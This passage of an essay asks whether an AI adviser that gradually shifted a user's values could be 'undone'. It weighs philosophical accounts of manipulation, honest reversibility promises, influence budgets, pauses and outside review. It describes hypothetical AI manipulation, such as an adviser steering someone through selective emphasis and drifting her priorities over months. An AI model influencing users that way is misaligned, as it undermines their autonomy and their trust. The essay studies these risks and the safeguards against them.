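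The historical view may have the opposite problem of ruling out too much. Killmister argues that Mele's four conditions would rule out a good deal of ordinary upbringing. Children learn to love their parents and to trust evidence before they can assess either attitude, and as adults they can't simply drop them. Endorsing these attitudes later doesn't solve the problem, because people do so using habits of thought they acquired in the same way. Ruth probably loved her mother by the age of two. If that love was never autonomous, her original value failed the test too, so the restored one can't be less autonomous than the original.

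Mele's current condition largely avoids this problem. It concerns responsibility for actions, and it applies when manipulators, without a person's consent, suddenly and radically transform long-standing values that she was responsible for having. Bringing up a two-year-old doesn't meet that condition. Someone who holds a historical account can therefore object to particular kinds of interference without requiring anyone to have chosen all her values from scratch.

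With this limit, the historical view seems the better guide to what the company may claim. Frankfurt and Talbert may well be right about how Ruth's sister should treat her, because the sister has to deal with Ruth as she is now. But when the company says it has given Ruth *her* values back, it is making a claim about the past, and we can't tell from her present state of mind whether that claim is true.

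### Restoring a value and implanting one

The company's natural defence is that its treatment of Ruth differs from the dean's treatment of Beth, because Ruth used to put her family first, whereas Beth had never wanted to work like Ann.

Cyr's *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents* quotes another of Mele's cases, in which the manipulation is completely reversed. Sally was self-centred and somewhat cruel as a teenager, but worked hard to become one of the kindest people on Earth. One night, manipulators replace her values with a killer's. She murders a neighbour the next day, and when she falls asleep that evening, the manipulators undo everything they did to her.

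Philosophers mostly argue about whether Sally is responsible for the murder, but her restoration is more relevant here. She wakes up kind the next morning because the manipulators performed a second procedure, which, like the first, bypassed her judgement and was done without her consent. Yet it would be odd to say that her kindness now belongs to someone else, since she developed it herself and the manipulators only restored what they had removed.

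But if they had instead given her back the cruelty she had at fifteen, that would also have been a value she once held. Mele's four conditions would not count against the change, since she used to have attitudes that supported it. It still seems at least as bad as giving her a stranger's cruelty, because it would destroy years of her own work. So it matters how a person lost a value, as well as whether she held it before. Putting a value back restores something to her if someone took it away, but it is much closer to implanting a new one if she gave it up through her own reflection and effort.

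Ruth lost her old priority partly because of the adviser and partly because she came to like life in the city. A treatment that restored the priority to its earlier strength would therefore undo the adviser's influence but also override what she had learned, and nobody can measure how much of the change came from the adviser and how much from her.

The longer Ruth lives with her new values, the weaker the company's defence becomes. Sally was a killer for one day, but if Ruth spent fifteen years in the city and deliberately built her life around her independence, her city values would be long-standing and she would be responsible for them. If the company then restored her old values overnight without asking her, it would be doing something close to what the manipulators did to Sally on the first night.

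The company could avoid bypassing Ruth's judgement by persuading her with arguments. That would make it easier for her to regard the restored value as her own, but it could still be manipulation. Gorin describes a man who stands to inherit from his cousin. The man knows that his cousin would see no reason to live if God didn't exist, so he gives him the strongest arguments against God's existence, and the cousin kills himself. Gorin counts this as manipulation even though the arguments worked through the cousin's reason.

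Weimer argues that a person must keep control of a value, whatever its origin, so what happens after the treatment matters too. In an example from Mele, an addiction specialist called Alice deliberately becomes addicted to heroin to study it, later decides that the experiment is too dangerous, and finds that she can't stop. She chose to acquire the desire, but she no longer controls it. In Weimer's view, a firm commitment can still be autonomous. Martin Luther could be unable to give up his convictions and still hold them autonomously, as long as he could have reconsidered them if, say, he had learned that the Bible passages behind them were forged.

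Ruth's sister wants the reversal to last, and the surest way for the company to achieve that would be to fix the value so firmly that nothing could shift it. But then Ruth couldn't reconsider if her mother said that she had enjoyed having her Sundays free. If the company leaves the value open to revision, Ruth may give it up again, but if she thinks it over and keeps it, she has a better claim to call it her own.

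### The story Ruth would tell

Even a value that Ruth owns has to fit into the rest of her life. The philosopher Marya Schechtman argues that people become who they are partly by understanding their lives as stories, in which earlier events help explain later ones. In her account, a person must be able to explain her actions, at least roughly, through her story, and the story must fit the basic facts. The bioethicist David DeGrazia distinguishes this narrative identity from numerical identity, which concerns whether someone is still the same individual. The treatment wouldn't turn Ruth into another individual, but it could leave her unsure how to describe who she is.

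If she remembers the city, she has to explain why she left it, whereas her old devotion never needed such an explanation. She can't truthfully say she left because she missed her family, since she didn't miss them enough to return until the company changed her. She could truthfully say that a company made her miss them, but few people could say that comfortably at Sunday lunch. She would also remember being happy in the city, and would have to decide whether that happiness was a mistake, an illness, or a good part of her life that is now over.

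The company might try to spare her this by also removing her memories of those months, if anyone ever learned how. Ruth would then falsely remember caring about her family without interruption. Her bank statements would show eight months of rent and the sale of her share of the house. Her sister would remember a quarrel that Ruth didn't know about, and Ruth could neither apologise for it nor defend herself. A former colleague might greet her warmly in the street.

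Removing the memories would also stop Ruth from judging the treatment. Under Christman's newer test, she has to reflect on her value in light of how she came to have it, which she couldn't do without knowing how that happened. The company could tell her, but then she would again have to make sense of her time in the city, this time from other people's accounts. If it didn't tell her, she might sign up for the same adviser again. Keeping the memories therefore seems better, since Ruth could at least decide what to make of a story that is awkward but true.

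### Values that need an unbroken history

Many values can survive an interruption. A man who loses his love of music during a depression and regains it two years later doesn't love music any less because of the gap. Ruth's concern for her patients, her thrift and her enjoyment of time with her mother are similar, because each consists mostly of what she cares about and does now. If the company restored these values, she would regain nearly everything that mattered about them.

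Loyalty is different because it depends partly on what someone has already done. Suppose Ruth had promised her dying father that she would never leave her mother alone on a Sunday, and had kept the promise for eleven years until she moved. A treatment could make her care about the promise exactly as she used to, and she could start keeping it again, but nothing could make it true that she had always kept it. Pugh sets permanent facts of this kind aside as trivial, but for someone who took pride in never having missed a Sunday, the unbroken record is what was lost.

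Her sister might reply that the missed Sundays shouldn't count, because the adviser caused them. Nobody would call Ruth disloyal if she had spent those months in a coma. But she was awake and making choices, and the adviser influenced her far less drastically than the manipulators influenced Sally. *Quality of will and radical value reversals* argues that a father may be only partly to blame for neglecting his children, but still partly to blame, even if manipulators secretly made him selfish overnight. If that is right, the adviser's role in Ruth's move only partly excuses her.

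If Ruth excused the missed Sundays by saying they weren't really hers, she would have to say the same of the rest of her life in the city. She then couldn't easily take credit for doing a hard job well or for teaching her trainee.

People do repair broken loyalties, and a sister who left and came back may end up more trusted than one who never had the chance to leave. She earns that trust by seeing what she gave up and choosing to return. If the company restored Ruth's devotion directly, she would be devoted again without having made that choice, and her sister might reasonably wonder whether Ruth would have come back on her own.

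## What a promise of reversibility could truthfully say

The company told Ruth's sister that it could undo the change, and it has no evidence for that. But it could make smaller promises, some of which would be useful to Ruth. From weakest to strongest, they are:

| Promise | What the company would have to show | Could a company truthfully make it now? |
|---|---|---|
| We will stop influencing you when you ask | An outsider's check that the adviser and the company's other products have stopped contacting her | Yes |
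| We will delete our record of you | An audit of its live systems, its backups and any model it trained on her conversations | Mostly, since removing her data from a trained model is difficult |
| We recorded your earlier values | Dated answers from several sittings before she first used the adviser | Only if it asked her in time |
| Effects of this size usually fade by a certain date | A randomised trial of the same product, with similar use, that followed people until that date | Roughly, for one short political conversation, but not for months of advice |
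| We will help you if you want to change back | Help that exists, costs her nothing and comes with an honest success rate | Yes, if it admits that the success rate is unknown |
| We will restore you | A successful trial of reversal, a test precise enough for one person, an answer to her changed circumstances, and her consent | No |

The promise about fading is the easiest to overstate. A company might cite the ten-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues to reassure Ruth, but that study tested single conversations about policies and measured only average effects.

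Offering help is different from promising restoration. As a physiotherapist, Ruth can promise to work on a patient's knee for twelve weeks, but not that he will play football again. French law similarly distinguishes an obligation of means, which requires reasonable effort, from an obligation of result, which requires achieving the outcome. The company's reply to Ruth's sister implied an obligation of result. It could instead take on an obligation of means, preferably by paying for someone independent to help Ruth.

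Some of these promises conflict. If the company deletes everything it holds about Ruth, it also deletes any record of her earlier values and the transcripts that show how the adviser influenced her. She would be wise to ask for a copy first.

### Resetting a feed or a chatbot's memory

Companies already offer controls that can sound like an undo. TikTok and Instagram let users reset their recommendations. The system then starts again with little information about the user's tastes and learns them from what the user watches next. If months of recommendations have given someone a taste for videos about getting rich, he will probably keep choosing them, and the reset system will learn to recommend more.

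The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer an alternative to recommendations based on profiling, the automated analysis of a person's data. Some platforms added a chronological feed of the accounts a user follows. The digital rights group EDRi tested YouTube in February 2026 and found that people there could instead get recommendations without profiling only by switching off their viewing history and losing the record of what they had watched. The account setup screens never mentioned this alternative, according to *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), which EDRi submitted to the Belgian regulator.

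This is a complainant's account, but authorities have raised similar concerns. In a case against Meta, a court in Amsterdam found that the design of Facebook and Instagram seriously infringed users' autonomy. The European Data Protection Board (2025) advises platforms to present the options equally and not to nudge people towards profiling. EDRi argues that Google has a commercial reason to do the opposite, because people who leave the profiled feed may watch less and see fewer ads. The company behind Ruth's adviser could have a similar reason to make any help with changing back hard to find.

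Better design would let people change their feed more easily, but the experiment on X suggests that this wouldn't restore their earlier opinions. Losing their viewing history could even make those opinions harder to recover, since the history may be the best record of what influenced them.

Deleting a chatbot's memory has similar limits. Some chatbots store notes about a user between conversations and let the user erase them. If Ruth erased hers, the adviser would lose its note that she wants to advance her career, but she would probably tell it again the next evening. It would also lose any note that she once turned down two jobs to stay near her family, so it would have less reason to ask whether her present priorities were new.

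### What AI developers say about manipulation

AI developers have published rules about how their models may influence people. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids a model to steer a user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", including by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, but the main changes it lists in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters, such as how models should treat teenagers and respond to false premises.

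The AI company Anthropic sets similar standards for its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character and conduct the company intends them to have. Anthropic wants Claude to influence people only through legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and to encourage independent thinking rather than reliance on Claude. One reason it gives is that a model that nudges many people towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but they are not allowed to have it manipulate users against their own interests.

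These rules would forbid some of what could have happened to Ruth. An adviser that dwelt on her missed promotions and left out her happy evenings at her sister's would break both companies' rules on selective emphasis if it did so to steer or mislead her. But her adviser had no agenda, and much of its influence came from reasonable questions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether to break up with someone. In the recommended reply, the assistant leaves the decision to the user and asks when the feelings began to change. This reply is sensible, but someone who answers such questions every evening for eight months may still end up with different priorities.

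The rules also describe intended behaviour, which models don't always follow. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its released models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, partly because training can teach behaviour that nobody intended. It has published test scenarios to measure how well models comply. Those tests examine the model's replies, so a model could pass them all while its users' values slowly changed.

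Even perfect compliance with a rule about how a model may influence people would only make a harmful change less likely. The rule would not help anyone the model has already influenced.

### What the chance to go back is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why irreversible decisions call for extra caution. Suppose a government is deciding whether to flood a valley for a dam. If it waits, it can still build the dam later, but if it builds now and learns that the valley was worth more than the electricity, it can't get the valley back. Someone who compares only the average benefits of building and not building will ignore this difference and build too readily. Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

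An undo would have option value for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that using an adviser changes a person's values, and that the change has a 70% chance of being welcome. A welcome change is worth +10 and an unwelcome one −20. An undo that works reduces the loss from 20 to 2, which accounts for the time and trouble.

| Situation | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| No undo | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 1.0 |
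| The undo always works | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 | 6.4 |
| The undo works 40% of the time | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 20) | 3.2 |
| It works 40% of the time, and one in five of those harmed wants it | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × (0.2 × 12.8 + 0.8 × 20) | 1.4 |

The 12.8 in the last row is the average loss of a harmed person who tries the undo (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 20). A perfect undo adds 5.4 to the average, while the undo in the last row adds only about 0.4. It helps 8% of the people whom the change harmed (0.4 × 0.2), because most of them don't want it and it usually doesn't work for those who do.

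The last row rests on a disputed judgement, because it counts people as harmed by 20 points even though four in five of them don't want to go back. Some may have come to accept a bad change, but others may sincerely disagree that it was bad, as Ruth would. If their present view is right, the change was welcome and the 70% is too low.

Option value also depends on when people learn they have made a mistake. If a government learns what the valley is worth only after building the dam, it is too late. If Ruth came to regret the change only after selling her share of the house, much of the value of being able to undo it would already be gone.

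This suggests protecting Ruth's options before she commits. Kanwal and Tran propose that when an AI system is unsure what someone wants, it should favour actions that keep the person's future options open. OpenAI already asks its models to prefer reversible approaches when they carry out tasks, where the danger is something like deleting a file. An AI adviser could apply the same principle to Ruth's life by suggesting that she ask the clinic for a year's unpaid leave instead of resigning, and rent out her share of the house instead of selling it. If she later wanted to go home, she would have a job and a house to return to, and nobody would have had to alter her values.

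### Limiting how far an AI can move someone

A company could also limit its adviser's influence in the first place. The limit that Kanwal and Tran propose can be written as a formula. Let π be the way the AI behaves and π₀ some reference, such as a minimal version of the same adviser. Let θₜ be the person's preferences at step *t*. The gap between the two is

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]),

where E is the average over the ways events could unfold and *d* measures the distance between the two averages. The AI must satisfy two conditions:

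Δ(*t*) ≤ δ_max at every step, and

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*.

The first sets the largest gap allowed at any one time. The second sets a total budget, *B*, for the period up to step *T*.

Suppose the company measures Ruth's regard for her family monthly on a 100-point scale, with δ_max at 5 and *B* at 40. A lasting gap of 4 points would satisfy the first condition, but it would use 4 points of the budget every month and exceed the budget in the eleventh month. To stay within the budget, the adviser would have to close the gap by steering Ruth back. Nobody knows how to do that reliably, so the company would have to keep the gap small from the start.

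Penalizing duration makes sense if hysteresis affects values, because a small shift that lasts for years gives a person's surroundings more time to change. But the formula has two weaknesses.

δ_max limits the distance from the reference, though Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on the speed of change. The adviser could move Ruth by the full 5 points on the first evening. To limit speed, the company would need another condition, such as that the gap may grow by at most 1 point a month.

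The formula also compares averages, so large changes in opposite directions can cancel out. An adviser that was equally likely to push Ruth 20 points towards her family or 20 points away from it would have a gap of zero. A safer version would limit both the average shift and the chance of any large one.

The company also couldn't enforce a 5-point limit for Ruth alone, because an ordinary retest can't reliably detect a change that small in one person. But if it randomly gave some users a version of the adviser that discussed only savings, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 2 points with about 400 people in each group, assuming a standard deviation of 10. The company could then fix an adviser that was shifting its users too far, even without knowing which of them had changed.

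### Trial periods, pauses and outside review

In a trial period, people would use the adviser for a month, stop, and then decide whether to continue. Less of the change should remain if they stop early. In the simple model of Ruth's surroundings, 3.8 points of a 10-point change remain after five steps of influence, compared with 9.6 after sixty. But by the time people decide, the adviser may already have influenced their judgement. They might decide better if they wrote down before the trial what would make them stop, and later asked someone who knows them well whether it had happened.

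A pause could come just before an important decision. When Ruth mentioned the hospital's contract, the adviser could have told her that they had discussed her career most evenings that winter, and suggested that she stop consulting it for two weeks before she signed. Some of its influence might have faded by then, and she would have had time to talk to her sister. If she still wanted the job, she would at least have decided without the adviser's nightly encouragement.

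In the invented example, the unreliable undo helped 8% of the people harmed. If each person saved by a pause also lost 2 points, and the delay itself harmed nobody, the pause would do more good than the undo by stopping more than 8% of the harmful changes. If the delay made every user lose half a point, the pause would have to stop about 17% of those changes. That seems achievable, because people only have to hold off on a step they haven't yet taken, whereas an undo has to change what they want.

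Outside reviewers could check whether any of this works. A company has little reason to publish evidence that its product makes people neglect their families, so the reviewers should be able to choose the measures, run the comparison between groups and publish the results themselves. They should also look for what Franklin and colleagues, following other researchers, call "sludge", which includes needless obstacles that discourage people from doing what is good for them. For example, they could time how long a user takes to find the button that stops the adviser discussing personal matters.

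### Limits that also block welcome changes

All such limits can prevent good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose a man who gambles away his wages asks the adviser to help him care less about winning. A strict 5-point limit would make the adviser stop just as its help began to work. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that it is inadequate to compare people with how they would be if the AI left them alone when they are already on a path that includes addiction or violence. They suggest that in education, a fairer comparison might be with a human tutor, who is supposed to change what students care about.

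The distinction between legitimate and illegitimate value changes is central to Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*. A numerical limit also doesn't separate the two, because a gambler's recovery and a recruit's conversion to a cult could both measure as 20-point changes.

One partial solution is to ask people in advance which changes they would welcome. Franklin and colleagues use the term "preference-change preferences" for people's preferences about how their preferences form. The gambler could lift the limit for gambling and keep it for everything else. When Ruth signed up, she could have chosen to discuss only her savings, or asked the adviser to check with her before raising her family. Asking her would take little effort and wouldn't require anyone to measure her values.

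But people also change for the better in ways they never requested, and Ruth may be one of them. That is a reason to treat most limits as prompts for a conversation. If the company found that its adviser was shifting people like Ruth towards independence, it could tell her so and ask whether she wanted to keep discussing her career. A firm limit seems more appropriate for influence that depends on concealment, because people can't sensibly agree to something the company is hiding from them.

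### Whether promising an undo makes people careless

If Ruth believed the company could restore her old priorities, she might answer the adviser's questions more freely or resign sooner. The company might also become careless and spend less on testing the adviser if it thought it could reverse the effects later.

The invented numbers show how little extra carelessness it would take to cancel the benefit. Without an undo, 30% of the changes are unwelcome and the average value is 1. The following table shows how common unwelcome changes could become before people were no better off than with no undo at all:

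| Undo | Share of unwelcome changes at which its benefit disappears |
|---|---|
| Always works | 75% |
| Works 40% of the time | 39% |
| Works 40% of the time, and one in five of those harmed wants it | 31.5% |

With a perfect undo, people could safely be much less careful. With the weakest undo, a rise from 30% to 31.5% would wipe out the benefit. How people respond to a promise of reversibility is an empirical question, but the margin is so small that a company shouldn't assume their behaviour will stay the same.

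The main danger is overstating what the company can do. A button that stops the conversations is useful as long as nobody describes it as a way to restore a person's values. As with enhanced consent for psychedelics, the warning has to come before the person starts. The company could truthfully have told Ruth before her first conversation that she could stop at any time, but that she might want different things by then, and that it knew of no reliable way to change her back.
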